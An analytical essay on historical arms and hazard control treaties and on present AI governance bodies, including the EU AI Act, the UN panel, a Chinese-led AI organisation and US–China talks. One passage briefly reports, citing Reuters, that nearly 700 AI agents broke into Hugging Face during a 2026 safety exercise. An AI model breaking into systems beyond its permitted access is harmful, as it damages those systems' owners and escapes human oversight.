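The claim that pessimism stops governments from funding verification has the least direct support. The nearest parallel is the Canadian talk about voting, which concerns a small personal effort rather than a research budget. This claim should be easier to check than the others because governments record their spending. If it is right, funding for verification research should fall when officials become more pessimistic about a treaty, even if the technology and the rival's programme have not changed.

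## The record of states controlling nuclear, chemical and other hazards together

Governments have several times tried to control a dangerous technology together, with far more at stake than in an experiment. The first and boldest attempt came in June 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other states accepted an international authority over every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The plan failed within a year. Later treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on the gases that destroy the ozone layer, required less of states, and some of them worked.

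### An authority that would own the danger

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the American and British nuclear lead would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that after that, only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month.

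The State Department needed a policy to take to the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946 and reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants thought it unrealistic to rely only on an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons. They also thought that adding international inspectors would not provide adequate security.

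The Acheson-Lilienthal report concludes that rivalry between states makes inspection unworkable as the sole means of controlling nuclear technology, because the same materials and plants serve peaceful and military purposes. A reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. If rival states owned such plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with them.

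The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced nuclear fuel, and do all research on explosives. States and their citizens could still build safer reactors and do other research under licence. The authority would keep reviewing the boundary between safe and dangerous work, because new discoveries could move it in either direction.

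This would make breaches much easier to recognise. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, an inspector who finds a national one does not have to establish its purpose. The plan would also take less freedom from states than a general world government would. Acheson's committee praised this feature in its letter of transmittal (printed in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*) because the authority would control only what endangered international security and leave the rest to national and private bodies.

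In case the scheme failed, the consultants proposed keeping a strategic balance by spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would find its rivals equally well placed. States would get a warning and a fair start, but no guarantee of rescue. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment, and therefore depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

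The plan had serious gaps. It relied partly on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and it never worked well enough. The plan also left undecided what would happen to existing bombs and when the United States would stop making more.

### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of the episode's lessons for governing later technologies, reports that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. He kept the proposed international authority but gave private industry more of the mining and refining, and he made punishing violations central to the plan.

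Baruch's speech of 14 June, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences that should carry penalties fixed in advance, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and obstructing its work. The United Nations Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a state only if all five great powers agreed. Baruch wanted no veto in these cases, warning that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He raised the breakout problem at the start of nuclear diplomacy, estimating that a state that seized a plant might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

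Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention to ban atomic weapons. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, it would have required states to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko would not give up the veto. When other delegates asked him to explain the plan, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

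| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous work** | The authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, with a larger role for private firms | States keep their industries and promise to make no weapons |
| **Inspection** | By the authority, chiefly to find illicit mining | By the authority, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | By a committee under the Security Council, with few details |
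| **Breaches** | Other states get warning and have plants of their own | Fixed penalties and no veto | National courts, and a Security Council subject to the veto |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up during the transition, at no stated date | It gives them up once controls are working | It destroys them within three months |

In Kant's terms, Gromyko offered a voluntary federation with a common rule and almost no means of checking that states obeyed it. Baruch wanted something like a world republic for a single technology. But his authority would have had no army, so punishing a great power would still have meant other great powers going to war with it. Walter Lippmann, Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, saw that this made the veto much less important than Baruch supposed. If a state broke the treaty, the others could act against it whatever the Security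 Council decided.

The order of events mattered more. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to give up both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have lost its bombs within three months and then had to rely on Soviet promises.

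### Ten votes and two abstentions

The two sides moved closer on inspection in the autumn of 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's papers. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later.

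The commission voted on its report on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946) described the session for the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could work under their own rules and take day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but he still rejected any sanction without the agreement of all five great powers. Ten members voted for the report, including the United States, Britain, France and China, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The *Herald Tribune* called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it had no effect.

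Discussion continued into 1948. Soviet speakers now offered their own form of inspection. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Andrei Vyshinsky attacked the majority's plan as an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority. This was partly propaganda, but the fear had a basis, since most members of the early United Nations sided with Washington. Moscow would have seen an authority governed by majority vote much as Kant feared a weaker people would see a forced union, as law imposed by other states. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952.

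### A lost chance or none to lose

Historians who think the two governments missed an opportunity mostly start with American records. In *American Prometheus* (2005), a biography of Oppenheimer, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin treat Baruch's appointment as the end of a good-faith effort to avoid an arms race. They can point to the contrast between the two American plans and to the dismay of those who wrote the first, including Lilienthal, who noted in his journal that the news about Baruch had made him feel sick. Sherwin also looked back to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and they decided against it. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blames distrust on both sides, because neither would take the risks the other required.

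Historians who think there was no chance of agreement rely more on Soviet evidence. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway warns that the cables show careful attention to the negotiations but not a belief that agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped him do that. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

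Gromyko's recollection dates from long after the events, and he had reasons to present Soviet policy as realistic. The date of the crash programme is stronger evidence, but a government can build a weapon while it waits to see whether a treaty is possible, and the United States also kept making bombs during the talks. Stalin's reply to the Baruch plan does not show how he would have replied to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. His position on inspectors is clearer, since Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions inside the Soviet Union, and both American plans depended on them. Inspectors might also have identified targets for American bombers.

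Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that each of several causes was probably enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a mortal danger to Soviet leaders. American officials wanted the bomb to balance the Red Army in Europe while their own forces went home. The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Better diplomacy would not have removed these obstacles, and Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have, such as Stalin's early death or rough equality between the two sides' forces.

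They have the better case for 1946. Bohr's proposal of 1944 is harder to judge. Soviet spies had already reported on the American project, so Stalin would have learned little about the bomb from an official announcement, but something about his allies' intentions. It might have reduced the distrust of the following two years. Nothing in the Soviet record suggests that Stalin would then have accepted not having a bomb while the United States had one.

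### Did pessimism cause the failure?

The first American plan acknowledged that pessimism can fulfil itself, referring to "the terrible fear which can do so much to engender the very thing feared." Some of what followed fits this description well. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet leaders wanted bad publicity for the United States and information about its programme. Negotiators who foresee a refusal can be expected to bargain insincerely in this way.

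But the objection also requires that agreement was achievable at the outset, and it probably was not. Stalin stood to lose a great deal if he gave up his programme and the Americans kept their bombs. He seems to have seen little gain in joint restraint, because he did not greatly fear an arms race and thought he could catch up. If the loss was ten times the gain, then by the formula for the assurance game he would have needed to be about 91% sure of American good faith, and no speech by Baruch could have made him that sure.

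The most damaging mistake in Washington was the optimistic belief among military planners and officials that the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb because it lacked the uranium and the industry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Some officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Planners also overrated the American arsenal. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the United States had about seven. A government that expects a long monopoly sees little reason to trade it away. More accurate forecasts might have made American leaders readier to bargain, though they might also have strengthened those who wanted to attack first.

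Distrust therefore made the offers worse, though it probably did not decide the outcome. It also made the failure harder to learn from. If the United States had offered to stop making bombs during the talks, Stalin's answer would have shown much more about what he wanted. Neither side made an offer that the other could safely accept, so sceptics can cite a famous failure even though the strongest version of the plan was never tried.

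### Five later unions

Governments never returned to the idea of one authority owning the whole nuclear industry. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with superintelligent AI in mind, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The later record partly supports this. The five unions below are all still in force in 2026, and they differ widely in what they can make a member do.

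| | Entry | Common law | Inspection | Breaches | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Euratom (1957)** | The 27 members of the European Union | Binding rules and a court | Its own inspectors, for civil material | It can withhold fuel or take over a firm's management | By negotiation; Britain left in 2020 |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | 191 states have joined; India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never have | Different duties for nuclear and non-nuclear states | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Referral to the Security Council, with the veto | Three months' notice |
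| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Nearly 190 states | One ban for all | None | Complaint to the Security Council, with the veto | Three months' notice |
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | 198 parties, including every UN member | Members can tighten some limits by vote | National reports, checked by independent air monitoring | Advice, aid, warnings and loss of trading rights | One year's notice, after an initial four years |
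| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)** | 193 states | One ban for all | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on request | Loss of rights, or referral to the United Nations | 90 days' notice |

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, comes closest to the international atomic authority proposed in 1946. Its treaty makes the Community the legal owner of the special fissile materials in its members' civil industries, though the firms that hold them may use them freely. Its inspectors have access to sites, records and staff. The Community can also punish companies directly, a power few other international bodies have. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months after it broke the safeguards rules.

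Euratom, however, did not require its members to give up nuclear weapons, the issue on which the Baruch Plan failed. Its safeguards do not cover material for defence, and France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. The members were also allies with a common market and American protection. Euratom is good evidence that states will submit their civil nuclear industries to a shared law, but it provides little evidence about whether enemies would give up a weapon.

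### Inspectors, and what happens after they report

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they can expect access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them in 2026. His warning was the kind of gloomy forecast that prompts people to prevent what it predicts, though many of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb.

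The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. Iraq appeared to be a member in good standing until 1991, when inspectors who entered after the Gulf War uncovered a large secret programme. The agency had been checking the sites that Iraq declared. In response, it drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and more information, and more than 140 states have brought this into force.

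North Korea's case shows that inspection can detect a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but cannot ensure an effective response. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that its account of its plutonium was false. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it withdrew, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed no penalty for leaving. It did impose sanctions after North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by September 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

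The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better design for investigating suspected violations. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An accused state therefore cannot block an inspection with a single veto. But by the end of 2025, no member had requested such an inspection. Governments may have feared retaliatory requests or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

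The convention's main achievement is the destruction of the arsenals that states admitted having. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. These figures exclude any weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying.

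### A promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest modern case of Kant's league. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and nobody inspects them. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, signed in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on tainted meat. Defectors described the programme to Western governments from 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

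This is a hard case for anyone who thinks trust would be enough. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and Soviet leaders still chose to cheat. Some of them apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, their false pessimism helped cause a secret arms programme. But American restraint did not correct it, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check.

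Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the 1990s drafting an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defensive research and commercial secrets without catching determined violators. A working group has discussed compliance and verification since 2022, but the convention still has no inspectorate. The treaty does make biological weapons disreputable and gives governments a legal reason to shut down weapons programmes, but members still rely on spies, defectors and accidents to discover violations.

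### The union that governs by majority

The Montreal Protocol does best of the five on several of the tasks of control. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances came into force only after at least 11 parties representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to limit its use while the main users carried on as before. Members must not trade in the controlled substances with non-members. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply and have received billions of dollars from a common fund. A two-thirds majority can speed up the reduction of substances already on the list, and the decision binds members who voted against it. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which each state may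 refuse.

The Montreal Protocol is a voluntary federation with common laws. Kant gave his league no lawmaker, but the protocol's members have created one for a narrow subject while keeping the right to leave. The pressure on outsiders is mild enough to leave them a choice. It applies to the dangerous goods themselves, and outsiders who join receive help.

The Montreal Protocol survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air samples taken in other countries showed that someone was making the gas, so nobody had to enter a factory by force or settle a dispute about intentions.

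### Where strong states do the enforcing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty depends much more on power. American pressure ended South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan's in 1988. Both needed American protection more than they needed a bomb, so the United States could threaten to withdraw it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days after that. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which left the agency knowing less about Iran's nuclear material than it had before the attacks.

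Most members comply with the treaty without being forced to, because they feel safe without nuclear weapons or do not want them. In this they resemble members of a voluntary federation. South Africa even dismantled its own six bombs before it joined in 1991. In the hard cases, however, the result has depended on whether a powerful state cared enough to act and could do so at an acceptable risk. The risk was acceptable in Taiwan's case but too great in North Korea's, because North Korea could shell Seoul and had China as a neighbour.

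This kind of enforcement does not apply to the five recognised nuclear powers, which keep their weapons and their vetoes. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. Non-nuclear members have complained for decades that they accepted a law which the strongest states apply only to others. Kant warned about this inequality in his argument against forced union, and it gives every state that feels threatened a reason to want the status that protects the five.

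### What made success easier

The successes had several advantages that a negotiator cannot simply create, the clearest being the availability of substitutes. Chemical companies could sell other refrigerants, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits before the Montreal Protocol existed. Armies with protective suits and precise conventional weapons had little use for nerve gas. Nothing replaces a nuclear bomb in the same way, but an alliance with a nuclear power can make a country's own bomb seem unnecessary. When a technology has no substitute, a state that restrains itself alone loses more, so it must trust the others more.

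Control is also easier when there are few producers and outsiders can see the facilities. A handful of companies made most CFCs. Bess points out that nuclear plants are hard to hide. Chemical stockpiles filled guarded depots and took decades to burn or neutralise. By contrast, a vaccine laboratory can grow a pathogen for a weapon with much the same equipment and destroy the evidence in hours.

Biotechnology has few of the advantages that have helped states control other hazards. Some dangerous organisms exist in nature, many laboratories have the relevant skills, and defensive research can resemble offensive research. Its main advantage is that biological weapons have substitutes, so states with other powerful weapons gain little from one that may infect their own people. A terrorist group that wants to cause indiscriminate harm does not have that reason for restraint.

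Governments could monitor the training of advanced AI by watching the chips and data centres it uses, as Brundage suggests, much as they watch uranium enrichment. Monitoring a finished model would be harder, because it is a file that a thief can copy and that leaves no trace in the air. Advanced AI also has no obvious substitute, because customers pay for the same general ability that makes it dangerous. A frontier AI laboratory has no second product comparable to the other chemicals DuPont could still sell after giving up CFCs.

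Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences from the nuclear case. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. The value of more warheads levels off once a state can survive an attack and strike back, but nobody has identified such a point for AI. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, and the ozone negotiators of the 1980s had satellite images of the hole over Antarctica. Governments considering AI limits may have to act on arguments and test results before any comparable disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe think the present is easier in one respect, because today's great powers know more about one another and have less opposed economic systems than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did.

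### Famous treaties are a biased sample

These comparisons suggest which conditions matter, but they cannot show how likely success is, because people write mostly about treaties that worked and a few spectacular failures. They write less about proposals that never got out of committee, such as the plans for international control of aviation that governments discussed between the world wars, and almost nothing about ideas that officials dropped before anyone made an offer.

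Suppose that states made 40 serious attempts to control technologies, ten easy and 30 hard, and that 80% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones succeeded. There would be eight easy successes and three hard ones, for an overall success rate of about 28%. A historian who studied all 11 successes but only four of the 29 failures would find a rate of 73%. If two of those four failures were hard cases, hard attempts would appear to succeed 60% of the time instead of 10%.

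High compliance can be misleading in a similar way. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may keep most of their agreements because they mainly sign those that require little change. A ban on chemical weapons that armies hardly mind is weak evidence that the same governments would obey a ban on something they badly want. The record can also make control look harder than it is. The attempt to control atomic energy was an extreme first case, between two powers on the edge of a cold war, and its failure need not count heavily against a narrower agreement between states that trade with each other.

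Zaidi and Dafoe treat the years after 1945 as close to a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the result. They advise readers to focus less on the outcome than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. The five later unions call for the same caution because they are not independent of one another. The designers of each union knew about the earlier ones, the same great powers dominated most of the unions, and chemical weapons negotiators in the 1980s already had the example of a biological treaty without inspectors.

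## How AI arrangements between states compare with the model

Governments have several arrangements for AI, but none limits how capable a system may become. The five below differ most in what happens to a member that breaks the rules and in whether they include both the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models.

| | Members | Common law | Inspection | After a breach | Exit | Leading developers |
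|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union and its AI Act** | 27 states | Binding law and a court | National regulators, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | Fines on companies and on member states | Two years after notice, unless both sides agree otherwise | Neither, though their companies must comply to sell in the EU |
| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify, in Europe or elsewhere | Broad duties to protect rights | Each state supervises itself and reports to the others | Negotiation | About three months' notice | The United States has signed; China has not |
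| **United Nations panel and dialogue** | All UN members | None | None | No rules to break | No duties to leave | Both belong to the UN, but the United States opposed the panel |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 38 signatories | An agreement to cooperate | None announced | No penalties announced | A member would give up its share of joint projects | China only |
| **US–China dialogue and channel** | Two states | None published | None | No penalties | Either side can stop talking | Both |

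Neither of the two leading states belongs to the arrangement with the strongest law, and the arrangement designed for them has no published rules.

### A union that can fine its members

The European Union (EU) is the closest existing case of a voluntary union with a common legal order that it can enforce. Countries apply to join and may leave, but while they are members they must obey even laws they voted against. Most laws need the support of the European Parliament and of 55% of the member governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. National judges must apply EU law even when it conflicts with a national statute. If a government still refuses to comply, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it for every day of delay.

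In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a body that disciplined judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding.

In Kant's terms, the EU combines the free entry and exit of a voluntary federation with the public law of a world republic. It can enforce that law without an army because national judges and officials carry out most of it. This works only while they cooperate and while a government values EU money and the common market more than the policy in dispute. A government close to having a decisive weapon might value the weapon more than EU money and the common market.

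The EU also had an easier start than a union of rivals would have. It admits only European democracies, most of them military allies. It cannot expel a member that stops being a democracy. The other members can suspend that member's vote, but only if they all agree, and they have never done so.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans some uses of AI, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm. It also sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk, but the EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later. Controlling a technology requires keeping the rules up to date, and a common legislature can do this, but it can also use the same power to delay the rules.

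The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to controlling a powerful technology. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, ten times the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. The developer needs no licence from the EU, but must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order the developer to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

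None of this applies to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A member state could build a dangerous system for its army without breaking the Act. The members have put their civil industry under a common law but kept their weapons outside that law, as they did with Euratom. This fits Caranti's view of what states can delegate while remaining sovereign.

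### Why binding a company does not bind its government

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Foreign companies often find it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) treats the Act as another example, after earlier EU laws on data protection and online platforms.

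This gives the EU influence over companies in California and Hangzhou, but the Act does not bind the American or Chinese governments. The United States does not have to pass similar laws, admit European inspectors or stop a military programme. A company can also avoid the rules by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta decided not to release some of its new models in the EU because of uncertainty about European regulation. That protected Europeans from whatever risks those models posed to their users, but it would not protect them from someone who downloaded a model elsewhere and used it to help build a weapon.

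Rules tied to sales may also come too late, because an AI system can harm people in other countries before its developer tries to sell it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026.

The AI Act uses access to the European market to regulate products, and leaves foreign governments as free as before. An agreement between states would reach further because each government could police its own laboratories, including those that never export anything. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would use access to markets to push governments into doing this.

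### Kantian language in the AI Act and at the United Nations

Hasib and Eko compare the AI Act with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. They drew one set of categories, such as dignity, autonomy and accountability, from Kant's ethics. They drew a second set from what they call techno-governmentality, an extension of the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that institutions govern people partly by observing and classifying them. They tested the categories on about 10–15% of the text and then coded both documents line by line.

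Hasib and Eko found Kantian language throughout the EU's AI Act and the UN report. The Act says that AI should serve people, and the report rejects automated decisions to kill on legal and moral grounds. But Hasib and Eko argue that both documents pursue these aims mainly by sorting systems and people into risk categories. The Act acknowledges that live facial recognition in public makes people feel watched and discourages them from assembling, but it regulates the technology without banning it completely. The Act also rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market and lets many developers assess their own high-risk systems. Hasib and Eko conclude that technical experts are deciding what counts as an acceptable risk, and that the public should have more say.

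The study is a close reading of two texts, so it cannot show how regulators apply the law or whether anyone is safer or freer as a result. Hasib and Eko acknowledge that one text is binding and the other is advice. They also place transparency and accountability in both sets of categories, so the same clause can count as respect for persons or as a means of control, which makes it easier to find a conflict between the two.

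They draw on Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which concerns how individuals should treat one another. They do not use *Toward Perpetual Peace* or ask whether either arrangement resembles a federation. This affects their criticism of the Act's commercial basis, because Kant's political theory makes room for self-interest. Under that theory, a company that protects people's rights only to keep its customers is still doing what the law can demand. Their complaint about experts fits Kleingeld's reading of the theory better, since it concerns who decides a people's laws.

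### A treaty without inspectors and a panel without powers

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is open to states outside the EU. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU, and several countries outside Europe helped to draft the convention. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

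ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes the convention as binding on states that ratify it but shaped by the trade-offs needed for consensus. Those trade-offs were large. Each state may apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with the risks from those companies in some other way. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Parties report to one another on what they have done and settle disagreements by negotiation.

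The convention is closer in form to Kant's league than the EU is, because it has common rules, no power to compel and an easy exit. But it mainly protects people from AI used in their own country, whereas Kant's league protects states from each other. A government could respect every right in the convention and still build a system that threatened its neighbours. The United States signed in September 2024, but it would not have to carry out the convention's duties until it ratified. China took no part in the drafting.

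The United Nations includes every state with a leading developer but has asked much less of them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The experts serve as individuals and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a forum for governments to discuss AI, and meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Military AI is outside the scope of both the panel and the dialogue.

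The panel could still help with one cause of a race, which is that rival governments estimate the danger differently. An assessment they all accepted would bring their estimates closer together. But the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. American officials are unlikely to change their estimate because of a body they opposed.

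### The organisation in Shanghai

China has sponsored its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, so countries can sign both.

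The World AI Cooperation Organization will have a Council of member states to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. According to Klerk.ru's *Russia Becomes a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization*, it is meant to help countries share technology and experience, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and use AI in industry and medicine. None of these tasks involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what they build.

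The organisation therefore addresses the sharing of benefits, a task of control that the other four arrangements mostly neglect. Chatham House observes that many countries care more about obtaining AI than restraining it, which helps explain why 38 governments have signed. If China later attached safety conditions to this help, the organisation could become a means of control, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without such conditions, it may spread powerful AI to more countries before anyone has agreed how to manage the risks.

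The Council's voting rules allow some members to outvote others, which Kant's league does not. The lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and should decide by consensus, but that two-thirds of those voting can decide if consensus fails. If all 38 signatories were members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision if nobody abstained.

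Magliveras sees a problem in the early stages, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications and any two of three members could make decisions. China and one ally could then settle how the organisation works before most of the founders had joined. Founders that joined later would have agreed to the treaty but not to those decisions.

In November 2026, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted*. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for Russia's decree. The agreement cannot take effect without a third approval,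 so the date may apply only to the decree.

The United States has not signed, and the organisation cannot limit a race between the two leading states while one of them stays out. American officials may also see it as a Chinese bloc, whatever its members intend.

### Washington and Beijing

Only the dialogue announced in September 2026 deals directly with the rivalry between the two leading states. An earlier attempt went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

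That suspicion rests on more than prejudice, since a limit proposed by the leading country may preserve its advantage, and the United States was already restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That promise was easier to make because neither side had to give up a capability it wanted or let anyone verify its compliance.

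The talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Their view of the technology had changed, though neither clearly trusted the other more than before. This supports the earlier point that fear of a technology can lead states to favour restraint even when they still fear their rival. It also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, the American government had agreed to regular talks on AI's risks, though not to any limits.

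The two governments announced the result in slightly different words, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Both also announced a channel for reporting incidents. The White House text does not specify how the channel will work, which agencies will run it or what counts as an incident, according to Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026).

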